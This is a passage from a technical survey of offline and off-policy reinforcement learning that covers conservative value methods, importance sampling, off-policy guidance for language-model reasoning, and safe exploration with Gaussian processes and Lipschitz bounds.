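Batch-constrained Q-learning, developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps the agent close to recorded actions. A generative model learns which actions the data contain in similar states and proposes several candidates. Another network may adjust these slightly, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. If the environment has finitely many states and no randomness, an idealised version is guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any recorded state. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari data from a single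 policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of batch-constrained Q-learning did best. However, the agent cannot discover a good action unless the data contain a similar action in a similar state.

**Penalising other actions.** Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, lets the policy consider any action but adds a penalty to the training loss. In its most common form, the penalty is

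α · E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_{a from data} Q(s, a) ],

where E_s is the average over recorded states and α sets the strength. The first term is close to the highest estimated value in the state, and the second is the average value of the recorded actions. Suppose a state has one recorded action with a value of 10 and one untried action with an estimate of 15. Leaving out α, the penalty is about 5.0. It falls to 0.7 if the estimate drops to 10, and to less than 0.01 if it drops to 5. Training therefore has a reason to push the estimate down even after the overestimate has gone, so a good untried action may end up looking bad.

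If α is large enough, then with high probability the policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value in any recorded state, though estimates for individual actions may still be too high. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action in every recorded state, which is often untrue of real data. In experiments, the method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on data from a mixture of policies.

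The penalty hurts performance when good actions are rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated walking robots and found that conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random data grew. The theory explains why. For a policy that always takes one particular action, the underestimate at each step is proportional to 1/p − 1, where p is the share of the data in which the behaviour policy took that action. This factor is 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 10%.

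**Learning only from recorded actions.** Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never asks the network for the value of an unrecorded action. It replaces the maximum in the target with a state value V(s), which it fits to the recorded actions with the loss

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 the result approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values.

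Expectile regression avoids querying untried actions, but it can undervalue rare good ones. Suppose 90% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 4 and 10% are worth 10. With τ = 0.9, V(s) is 7, although the agent could get 10. Chen, Zhu and Ji explain in *ISEP* (2026) that practitioners usually set τ between 0.7 and 0.9 because higher settings leave too little data to learn from.

*Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for these methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The averages below come from 15 walking and running datasets and six in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

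| Method | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the data | 52.3 | 20.6 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 68.9 | 65.4 |

The three remedies score about the same on walking and running tasks. In the mazes, implicit Q-learning scores much higher than the other two, even though it learns only from recorded actions. A maze agent may need to combine pieces of different routes, which it can do without trying any new actions.

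### Going slightly beyond the data

Several methods from 2026 try to recover some of what these remedies give up. Yang and colleagues start with the value that implicit Q-learning would use and add part of the difference between it and the estimated value of nearby actions. If the first value is 10, nearby actions are estimated at 15, and the method adds a quarter of the difference, the result is 11.25. The preceding state then gets a value of about 10.1, compared with 13.5 under ordinary Q-learning. If an error of this size occurs at every step, the total error can still reach about 11, but it could reach 45 if the method added the full difference.

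Adding the method to implicit Q-learning raised the average score on nine datasets from 76.9 to 84.1. Its performance depends on how far it searches beyond the policy's chosen action. On one dataset for a hopping robot, widening the search too far lowered the score from 111 to 74. The researchers chose the settings separately for each task, which would be difficult for someone who could not test the resulting policies.

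Chen, Zhu and Ji instead train the state value partly on actions that the current policy proposes, with a parameter p setting their share. They illustrate the risk of setting p too high with a single decision. The recorded actions fill a square, the best action lies at one corner, and a danger zone with a reward of −1,000 lies further out in the same direction. The policy settled near the best action when p was 0.3 or 0.5, but went into the danger zone when p was 1. On the D4RL tasks, values of 0.3 to 0.5 also worked best, and training diverged at 0.9 or above.

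The "safety guarantee" concerns overestimated values and does not limit harm. It requires p to stay below a threshold that depends on how far the recorded actions fall short of the best ones, a gap the user normally doesn't know. If rewards are never negative, p = 0.5 meets this condition only when the recorded actions have zero value. The theorem therefore does not otherwise cover p = 0.5, one of the settings that worked best in practice.

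A more selective approach judges each unrecorded action by the state it seems to lead to. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to predict that state, so its method is not strictly model-free. The model predicts only one step ahead, which limits the build-up of errors that leads other methods to cut imagined trajectories short. An unrecorded action earns a bonus if the predicted state resembles the data and is worth at least as much as the state reached by the best recorded action. Otherwise, training pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible return.

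The method averaged 93.2 on nine walking and running datasets, compared with 77.6 for conservative Q-learning. Little of this advantage comes from telling good unrecorded actions from bad ones, since a version that penalised all of them equally still averaged 91.6. This suggests that detecting unfamiliar actions better matters more. The rule permits new actions only if they lead to familiar states, so it would still stop the corridor robot at position 4.

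Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that when an agent faces new situations, the pattern of pessimism (how value estimates are lowered) matters more than its amount. They trained a network to control a simulated two-joint arm in four positions, each a quarter-turn apart, and tested it in other positions, where the best possible score was about 1. When they lowered the value estimates in the same way in all four training positions, the network scored 0.99 in the new ones, even with a penalty ten times the maximum return. An uneven penalty of only a tenth of the maximum return lowered the score to 0.73.

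Offline data often produce uneven pessimism because they cover some situations better than others. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained the policy to give the same output when the whole scene was rotated 90 degrees. With implicit Q-learning and mediocre data from a single position, this raised the test score from 0.32 to 0.85. The technique requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and the corridor has no symmetry relating the floor at position 8 to the floor at position 4.

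## How does one policy's exploration help optimise another?

The methods in the previous section learn values and derive a policy from them. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run it, see which actions led to high returns, and make those actions more likely. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the direction of steepest improvement is

∇J(θ) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) Q^π(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) / (1 − γ),

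where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. For a state that the policy never reaches, d^π is zero, so the state adds nothing to the gradient however valuable it might be. A neural network may still change its behaviour there, but only as a side effect of what it learns elsewhere.

In the ten-step combination lock, this can stall learning completely, because a random policy almost never opens the lock and every failed episode gives a gradient estimate of zero.

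If episodes could start anywhere in the row, the agent could start from the tenth state and find the right one of the four actions after about 4 attempts on average. It could then start from the ninth state, and so on backwards, needing only about 40 episodes in total (ignoring those needed to average out the noisy reward). *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a gap of this kind. In the worst case, the number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the task for ordinary policy gradients, but only polynomially for a version that starts from points along successful trajectories.

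Their learner is a language model, which can start midway through a solution if someone gives it the first part. Starting midway is harder for physical agents. Someone would have to place the corridor robot at position 6, which would already test the floor there. Without such resets, the learner has to use other policies' trajectories as they are.

### Reweighting another policy's trajectories

Importance sampling corrects for the fact that a different policy chose the recorded actions. Write b for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy. Under π, a two-step trajectory τ has probability

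p_π(τ) = p(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁),

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The probability under b, p_b(τ), has the same form. Multiplying and dividing by p_b(τ) gives

J(π) = Σ_τ p_π(τ) R(τ) = Σ_τ p_b(τ) · w(τ) · R(τ), with w(τ) = p_π(τ) / p_b(τ),

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that b produces, so recordings from b are enough to estimate it. The environment's own probabilities cancel in the weight, which leaves

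w(τ) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)].

Suppose the corridor robot starts at position 2 and takes two steps, each time moving forward or staying put. The behaviour policy moves forward 50% of the time and the target policy 80%. The reward here is 1 if the robot ends at position 4 and 0 otherwise.

| Actions | Probability under b | Probability under π | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
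| forward, forward | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 1 |
| forward, stay | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 |
| stay, forward | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 |
| stay, stay | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 |

The average of weight times reward over b's runs is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, which is the target policy's success rate. The learner can correct a policy gradient the same way, by multiplying each trajectory's contribution by its weight.

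The weights always average 1, but they spread out as trajectories get longer. In this example, each further step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.36, so the variance after H steps is 1.36^H − 1, which is about 0.85 for two steps, 21 for ten and 4.8 million for fifty. When trajectories are long, a few with huge weights dominate the estimate. In general, the variance equals the χ² divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies distribute their trajectories, as Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues note in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025). Per-decision importance sampling reduces the problem by weighting each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, since later actions can't affect it, but the last reward is still weighted by the full product.

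Reweighting cannot solve the coverage problem. If b never takes an action that π might take, the weight for any trajectory containing that action has a zero in its denominator and is undefined. The calculation raises no error, because no such trajectory appears in the data. For example, if b never steps forward from position 3, every recorded run has a reward of 0, and the estimated success rate is 0 instead of 0.64, however many runs there are.

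### Reusing an agent's old trajectories

The most readily available data from other policies is often the learner's own earlier trajectories. Plain policy gradient methods discard each batch of trajectories after one update, although every earlier version of the policy was a slightly different behaviour policy and may have visited states that the current one avoids.

Montenegro and colleagues prove that keeping all these trajectories can speed up learning. They measure speed by the number of trajectories needed to reach an approximately stationary point, where the squared length of the gradient is at most ε. Plain methods need on the order of 1/ε², and the best earlier methods, most of which reuse old gradients instead of trajectories, need 1/ε^1.5. Their algorithm, Retrospective Policy Gradient, needs about 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, these rates correspond to 10,000, 1,000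 and 100 trajectories, ignoring constants.

The difficulty is combining data from many policies. The standard method weights each trajectory by comparing its probability under the current policy with its total probability under all versions of the policy so far. This keeps the weights bounded, but each new version depends on trajectories from earlier ones, and this circularity biases the estimate. The new algorithm avoids the circularity and uses a "power mean" correction to limit extreme weights.

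The proof assumes that the variance of the weights is bounded, which is plausible while the policy changes slowly but not if the new policy relies on actions that the old ones rarely took. The convergence criterion is also weak, since the random policy in the combination lock has a gradient close to zero and so already counts as approximately stationary. Reusing trajectories makes better use of the data the agent has already collected, but doesn't lead it to new states.

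### Choosing the policy that collects the data

If someone can choose the behaviour policy, the target policy itself is usually not the best choice. Papini, Manganini and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, derive the distribution of trajectories that gives the least noisy gradient estimate. Let g(τ) be the gradient estimate from a single trajectory and ‖g(τ)‖ its length. The best distribution is

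p_best(τ) ∝ p_π(τ) · ‖g(τ)‖,

so it samples a trajectory more often the more that trajectory would change the policy. Suppose only 1% of the target policy's trajectories earn any reward, and these all give the same gradient estimate, of length 1. Sampling from the target policy gives a variance of 0.0099 per trajectory. The best distribution would sample only the informative 1%, and its variance would be zero.

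No real policy can produce exactly this distribution, because the environment partly determines each trajectory. Papini and colleagues therefore use the trajectories collected so far to fit the closest behaviour policy they can. They also mix in data from the target policy, which limits the weights. If half the trajectories come from the target policy, no weight can exceed 2. In their experiments, the gradient estimates were less noisy and the agent learned faster. But fitting the behaviour policy requires some informative trajectories to begin with, and in the lock there would be none.

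A policy chosen only to reduce noise may be dangerous to run. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) addresses this for the simpler task of estimating a policy's return. Its method minimises variance over behaviour policies whose expected cost is at most (1 + κ) times that of the target policy, where κ is a tolerance the user sets (ε in the paper). The target policy itself meets this condition, so a solution always exists and its variance is never higher than the target policy's.

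A decision with two actions shows the trade-off. The target policy chooses each half the time. One action earns 1 at no cost, and the other earns 9 at a cost of 1. Running the target policy gives estimates with a variance of 16. Choosing the second action 90% of the time would reduce the variance to zero but raise the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.9. With κ = 0.2, the behaviour policy may choose the second action 60% of the time, which lowers the variance to about 9.4. With κ = 0, it cannot reduce the variance.

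Chen and colleagues nevertheless reduced both variance and cost in their experiments with κ = 0, which is possible when the informative actions aren't the high-cost ones. But the limit is relative to the target policy's cost, so if the target policy is dangerous, a behaviour policy with no higher cost may be just as dangerous.

### One policy explores, another learns from the results

A more radical option is to use one policy to explore, then train another on everything the first one recorded. The explorer doesn't need to perform the task well, and the final policy can learn without taking any exploratory risks.

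In reward-free exploration, the explorer doesn't even know what the task will be. Its aim is to collect data from which an agent could later learn a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested this idea with neural networks on simulated robots. Their procedure, ExORL, has three steps:

1. An explorer collects transitions without any task reward, usually a million steps.
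2. The researchers choose a task and compute the reward for every recorded transition.
3. An offline algorithm learns a policy from the labelled data.

They compared nine explorers. One acted at random, and the others sought out states that were hard to predict, tried to cover as many states as possible, or learned a varied set of skills. They then trained agents on the collected data with five algorithms. Three were designed for offline learning, including conservative Q-learning, and a fourth imitated the behaviour in the data. The fifth was TD3, which is designed for agents that can act in the environment while they learn and has no protection against extrapolation error.

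TD3 usually did best. The researchers suggest that varied data reduce extrapolation and let an algorithm combine pieces of trajectories more freely, so pessimism hurts performance more than it helps. They also compared exploratory data for a simulated walker with data from an agent that was learning to stand. Across four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping), TD3 performed 106% better on average with the exploratory data. One reward-free dataset was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking.

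Exploring more widely was not always better. With a simulated robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight purposeful explorers, which moved the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. On a running task with another robot, the final policy performed much worse than the best one, probably because the explorers had found too little of the high-reward region. These experiments ran in simulators, where the explorers had no safety limits, but in a real corridor an explorer that seeks unfamiliar states would soon move onto the weak floor.

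Separating the exploring policy from the final policy also helps when the reward is known. Explorers often receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and the bonus distorts what they learn. A bonus of 1/√n after n visits, for instance, is still 0.1 after 100 visits. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Offline Retraining for Online RL* that in practice such bonuses do not fade within the time available and sometimes grow. They therefore train the explorer on reward plus bonus. In a final step they call offline retraining, they train a second policy from scratch on all the data, using a pessimistic algorithm and no bonus.

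In one illustration, an agent starts with demonstrations of a long route over a wall, although a shorter route leads under it. The agent finds the shorter route only when it receives an exploration bonus, but the bonus also makes it keep wandering off to explore. A second policy trained on the same data takes the shorter route directly.

Across six tasks with a simulated hand and a kitchen robot, retraining raised the average score of implicit Q-learning from 66.7 to 84.3. It raised the average of another algorithm, Cal-QL, from 65.6 to 75.0, although the score fell from 85 to 72 on one kitchen task. On two movement tasks with rare rewards and no initial data, average success rose from 27.5% to 73%. A second policy trained from scratch with the bonus still in place did much worse, so a fresh start alone does not explain the gains.

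Pessimism was essential. When Mark and colleagues trained TD3 on the same data for two tasks, its value estimates exploded and it learned nothing useful. They used environments too large for the explorer to cover, which may explain why their result seems to contradict ExORL's. The second policy is in the same position as the passive agent in the tandem experiments, and it seems to need pessimism unless the data leave few gaps.

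Even with good coverage, the second policy can learn the wrong thing. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, study policies that use the same parameters in every state, as neural networks do. Suppose 90% of the data come from state A and 10% from state B, while a good policy would spend half its time in each. A change that gains 0.2 in A and loses 1 in B averages a gain of 0.08 over the data, but a loss of 0.4 over the good policy's mix of states. Li and colleagues prove that a natural update rule can fail in this way at every step after the first, even with unlimited data and accurate values. One of their alternatives fits the update by least squares, which squares the errors so that gains and losses can't cancel.

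Most exploration methods change their behaviour as data come in, which makes them hard to check in advance. *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (Zhang and Zanette, 2023) instead uses an existing dataset to design one exploration policy that stays fixed while it runs. The lower bound for the combination lock applies to fixed policies chosen with no knowledge of the environment, and a dataset provides some. The design combines optimism and pessimism, and directs the policy to explore further within a part of the environment that the dataset already describes. In the corridor, such a policy could collect more readings up to position 4, but the recordings offer no basis for planning beyond that.

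### When a language model's own attempts never succeed

The same issue arises in training language models to solve maths problems, where failure does no damage. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of solutions to each problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation.) If one of eight attempts succeeds, it scores +0.875 and each of the others scores −0.125. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, all eight attempts fail in about 99% of groups.

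*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect in a simulation. After three passes through the training data, GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. When the learner could also use outside guidance, accuracy on hard problems rose to 99.5%, although the guidance was wrong for three of the eight types of hard decision. The learner accepted an average of only 7.4 guided solutions per run, which was enough because the same hard decisions recurred across problems.

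*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that groups one solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, with seven of the learner's own. If all seven fail, the borrowed solution scores +0.875. If all seven succeed, it scores zero, and the learner is not trained to imitate it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six maths benchmarks, against 45.5 when trained only on its own attempts. When a weaker model was trained on hard problems, its reward fell to zero with ordinary training but kept rising with LUFFY.

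A correct importance weight divides the learner's probability for each token by the stronger model's. Yan and colleagues replaced the stronger model's probability with 1, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. The weight then equals the learner's probability, so the learner hardly responds to the tokens it gives the lowest probability, which may be the ones it most needs to learn. A token with a probability of 1% gets about 4% of the gradient of a token with a probability of 50%. Early scores rose quickly, but the learner's answers soon became too uniform and its advantage over ordinary training disappeared. The researchers fixed this by replacing each weight x with x/(x + 0.1), which makes the gradient for the 1% token slightly larger than that for the 50% token.

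*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler approach, imitating the stronger model's solutions and then applying ordinary reinforcement learning, does better than LUFFY and similar methods once a software bug in the optimiser is fixed. LUFFY had appeared to beat this approach because the imitation stage scored poorly, which the paper attributes mainly to the bug. The bug did not affect LUFFY, so LUFFY's gain over ordinary training does not depend on it.

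Imitation works less well when there are few solutions to copy. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that their model had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. Imitating this small set left the model with too little variety to explore. Using the solutions directly with importance weights made the gradients much noisier and training unstable. Their method, PrefixRL, gives the model the first 40–80% of a correct solution and lets it complete the rest. The model never trains on the part it is given, so the method needs no importance weights.

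PrefixRL reached the same training reward as imitation followed by reinforcement learning with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, first-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. The model also improved on complete problems when it had trained only on partly solved ones. The proof does not explain this, and it could not happen with a lookup table, where each state has its own entry. The network must be applying what it learned in later states to earlier ones. This transfer was much slower when training used only very long prefixes.

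Another approach is to make the borrowed solution resemble what the learner might have written. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PICO, which is used only when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail. A teacher model has access to an expert solution, but the learner does not. Each lists its most likely next tokens, and PICO picks from the tokens on both lists according to the learner's probabilities. This produced a correct solution for up to 80% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. With a model of 4 billion parameters, PICO averaged 32.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 29.8 for LUFFY and 27.9 for GRPO. On the four maths benchmarks, it averaged 37.2, compared with 33.8 when the teacher wrote the solutions alone.

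The evidence on importance weights is mixed. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) note in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* that leaving them out often gives better results with language models, and attribute this to a hidden form of pessimism. In PICO, however, removing the weights lowered the maths average from 37.2 to 35.3. This may be because PICO keeps its borrowed solutions close to what the learner would write, so the weights vary little and add little noise.

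*MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outside help is useful. In its method, a second model checks the learner's work at intervals, replaces a wrong step with a short correction, and lets the learner continue. More corrections let the learner reach more correct solutions, but they also make the text less like what the learner would produce alone. Performance was best with a moderate amount of correction. The method stops the corrections after an early phase of training because the second model is sometimes wrong and the learner needs less help as it improves.

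## When does smoothness reveal whether an unvisited state is safe?

As the two-corridor example showed, recordings alone cannot establish that a state they do not include is safe, because an environment where that state is dangerous could have produced the same recordings. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) call safe exploration "hopeless" without assumptions. They assume that the agent knows at least one safe option to start from and that similar options give similar results.

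The second assumption excludes functions that change too quickly. If the new state is safe under every remaining function, that proves the state is safe, so the agent can go there. But if the assumption wrongly excludes the true function, the proof fails and the agent may enter an unsafe state.

### The Lipschitz rule

Let r(s) be the safety of state s, such as the floor's margin in the corridor (in this section, r is not a reward), and let h be the lowest safe value. The Lipschitz assumption is

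|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · dist(s, s′),

where dist(s, s′) is the distance between the two states and L is the Lipschitz constant. If the agent has measured r(s′) to within ε, it can certify state s whenever

r(s′) − ε − L · dist(s, s′) ≥ h.

The first two terms give the lowest possible safety value at s′, and the third is the most that safety could fall between s′ and s.

Suppose the recorded margin at position 4 is 3, accurate to within ε = 0.5, and h = 0. The robot can then certify the next 2.5/L metres. The true margin falls by exactly 1 per metre, but the robot is not given this rate and has to use an assumed value for L. In the table below, the robot can stop anywhere, and its readings happen to equal the true margin, although they are guaranteed only to within 0.5.

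| Assumed L | Certified from the reading at position 4 | Certified after further visits | Is the floor safe that far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up to 9 | the floor cracks first | no |
| 1 | up to 6.5 | up to 6.5 | yes |
| 2 | up to 5.25 | approaches 6.5 | yes |

With L = 1, the recordings already certify everything the robot could certify by going there, so someone could plan the whole walk before the robot moves. With L = 2, the robot has to go to 5.25 and take a reading. The margin there is 1.75, which extends the certified stretch to 5.875, and a reading at that point extends it to about 6.19. Each visit halves the remaining distance to 6.5. The recordings provide a starting point, but each extension needs a reading from a place the earlier controller never reached. An overcautious assumption can therefore make active exploration necessary where passive data would have been enough.

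Visits can still be necessary even with the correct L, because L describes the steepest change anywhere. If the floor were level from position 4 onwards, the recordings would still certify only the stretch up to 6.5, and the robot would have to walk there to learn that it could go further. On the actual floor, no visit extends the stretch beyond 6.5, because the margin there is no larger than the measurement error. More accurate readings would raise the limit to 6.9 with ε = 0.1 and L = 1.

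The size of the robot's steps also limits how far it can explore. If it can move only in whole metres and assumes L = 2, it walks to 5 and certifies the floor up to 5.75. It stops at 5 because the next step would take it to 6, beyond the certified floor.

With L = 0.5, the robot would walk onto the weak floor. Using more of the recordings would make this worse, because the rule needs only one known state to certify a new one. The margin of 7 at position 0 would certify the entire corridor, whatever the readings further along. The same recordings show that L = 0.5 is too low. The measured margin falls from 7 to 3 over four metres, and measurement errors can explain at most 1 of that drop, so the true margin must fall by at least 0.75 per metre somewhere.

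Such a check can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the second corridor, where the floor gives way at 5, the recordings are consistent with L = 1, but a robot that assumed L = 1 would fall through.

### Gaussian processes, kernels and confidence intervals

The Lipschitz rule uses one measurement at a time. To combine many noisy measurements, researchers often use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. For any list of states, it gives a joint normal distribution of the function's values there. A kernel k(s, s′) sets how strongly the values at two states vary together. A common choice is

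k(s, s′) = v² exp( −dist(s, s′)² / (2ℓ²) ),

where v is the typical size of the values and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which values remain closely related.

Once the agent has some readings, the process gives each state a mean μ(s), which is the best estimate, and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near the readings and grows with distance from them. The confidence interval is

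μ(s) ± √β · σ(s),

where β sets how cautious the agent is. A state counts as safe if the lower end of its interval is at least h.

Suppose the estimated margin is 0 everywhere before any data, v = 3, and the robot has one exact reading of 3 at position 4. Let ρ = k(s, 4)/v², which is 1 at position 4 and falls towards 0 further away. The mean is 3ρ and the standard deviation is 3√(1 − ρ²). With a length scale of 4 metres, the mean at position 5 is 2.9 and the standard deviation is 0.74. Two standard deviations below the mean is 1.4, so position 5 counts as safe. At position 6 this bound is −0.2, and the certified stretch ends at about 5.9. It would end at 4.9 with a length scale of 2 metres, and at 8.7 with 10 metres, which is well beyond the point where the floor fails.

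A length scale that is too long is therefore as dangerous as a Lipschitz constant that is too small. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) has no explicit list of safe states from which to measure distances, so it deliberately relies on a suitable length scale to extend the safe area roughly as the Lipschitz rule would.

The interval must also be wide enough. For a guarantee, the true function has to lie inside the intervals at all states and at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. Sui and colleagues achieve this with

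β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where t counts the readings and γ_t is the most information that t readings could give about the function. B is a bound on the function's squared norm, a measure of how large and how rough it is relative to the kernel. The norm belongs to a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which each kernel defines. A function that changes sharply over distances much shorter than the length scale has a large norm, or none at all.

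### Growing a safe set

Once the agent has visited a newly certified state, it can use the readings there to certify others. Sui and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It chooses among options, such as settings for a medical device, and can try any certified option immediately. In each round, it tries the most uncertain of the options that might be the best or might help to certify new ones.

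Repeatedly applying the Lipschitz rule eventually stops adding options to the safe set. Sui and colleagues point out that an algorithm that can learn the function only to within ε will never certify anything outside this final set. They therefore compare SafeOpt with the best option inside the set, which may be much worse than the best option overall. If the corridor's floor were sound again from position 9 onwards, the robot could never get there by exploring carefully. Their theorem says that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe options and finds one within ε of the best reachable option after a finite number of rounds. They tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for patients with injuries.

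A robot cannot jump to any state it has certified. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to agents that have to travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It starts in a small set of states known to be safe and repeats these steps:

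1. Compute a confidence interval for the safety of every state.
2. Certify each state s for which some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies low(s′) − L · dist(s, s′) ≥ h, where low(s′) is the lower end of the interval at s′.
3. Of the certified states, keep those that the agent can reach in one step from the current safe set and from which it can return to that set through certified states.
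4. Find the expanders, which are safe states where a reading at the upper end of the interval would certify at least one new state.
5. Walk through certified states to the expander with the widest interval, and take a reading there.

The algorithm stops when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are narrower than the chosen accuracy ε.

SafeOpt lacks step 3. A patch of sound floor surrounded by weak floor is safe, but the robot cannot reach it. The robot also needs a way back from any state it enters. Without the expanders in step 4, the agent might waste time taking many readings in the middle of the safe area, where new readings cannot extend it.

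If the safety function satisfies the smoothness assumptions and β follows the formula above, the theorem gives two guarantees, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is that every state the agent passes through during the whole run is safe. The second is that, after a finite number of readings, the agent has certified every state it could safely reach with measurements accurate to ε, and no state outside the set it could reach with perfect measurements. If the corridor robot can stop anywhere, those two sets end at 6.5 and 7.

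The number of readings needed grows in proportion to the number of safely reachable states and to 1/ε². It also grows with β and γ, so it is larger when the safety function may change quickly. The count excludes the agent's steps between readings, which are usually far more numerous.

### The simulated Mars rover

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of real Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. A simulated rover could move up, down, left or right, and trying to climb a slope steeper than 30° might damage it. The researchers set the safety limit at 25° to leave room for error. Safety depended on the direction of travel, since a rover can drive down a slope that it cannot climb. The map included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

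In 525 iterations, the rover explored more than 80% of the area that it could safely reach, without entering the crater or trying an unsafe climb. Four other versions show which parts of the method mattered:

- Without the requirement to return, the rover soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually tried an unsafe action.
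- Moving at random, it explored for a while and then tried an unsafe action.
- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because the researchers changed three of its settings. They certified states directly from the confidence intervals and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. They also tuned the kernel to a length scale of 14.5 metres, because one-metre squares were too coarse for more cautious settings to certify the next square. The corridor robot stops at position 5 for the same reason when it assumes L = 2.

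The third change was to fix β at 2. Even with γ_t as low as 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a β of more than 44,000 by the tenth reading, which makes the intervals about 150 times as wide. With intervals that wide, the method would rarely certify a state as safe. Turchetta and colleagues say they chose this value to aim for safety in each iteration separately, which allows the risk to add up over 525 iterations. The run shows that the method can work on realistic terrain with well-chosen settings, but gives little idea of how often the method would fail on other maps.

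### Safety that changes over time

SafeMDP assumes that a safe state remains safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) drops this assumption. Its motivating example is a rover near the Moon's poles, where the light needed for power and visibility changes greatly over time. The method uses one Lipschitz constant for space and another for time, and subtracts an allowance for each from the last lower bound on safety.

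Old recordings then certify fewer states. Suppose the corridor's margin can fall by up to 0.1 per hour, and L = 1 for distance. A fresh reading of 3 at position 4 certifies the floor up to 6.5. After ten hours it certifies only up to 5.5, after 25 hours only position 4 itself, and after 26 hours nothing. An agent that learns from other policies' trajectories therefore needs to know the time of each reading as well as its position.

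A shrinking safe set also makes it harder to guarantee a way back, because a state that was safe when the agent left may no longer be safe when it returns. Wachi and colleagues therefore require that the agent be able to return to states that will still be safe at the next step, which they identify with a cautious Lipschitz estimate. They choose each target to keep as many states as possible certified even if future readings are the worst possible. They tested the method in simulations, one of which used real lunar terrain.

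### Analogies between distant situations

Two situations can be alike even when they are far apart. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope just above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The ropes are far apart, and a fall from the high one is much worse. But the same movement has the same effect on the walker's balance on both ropes, so the walker can learn about the high rope without stepping onto it.

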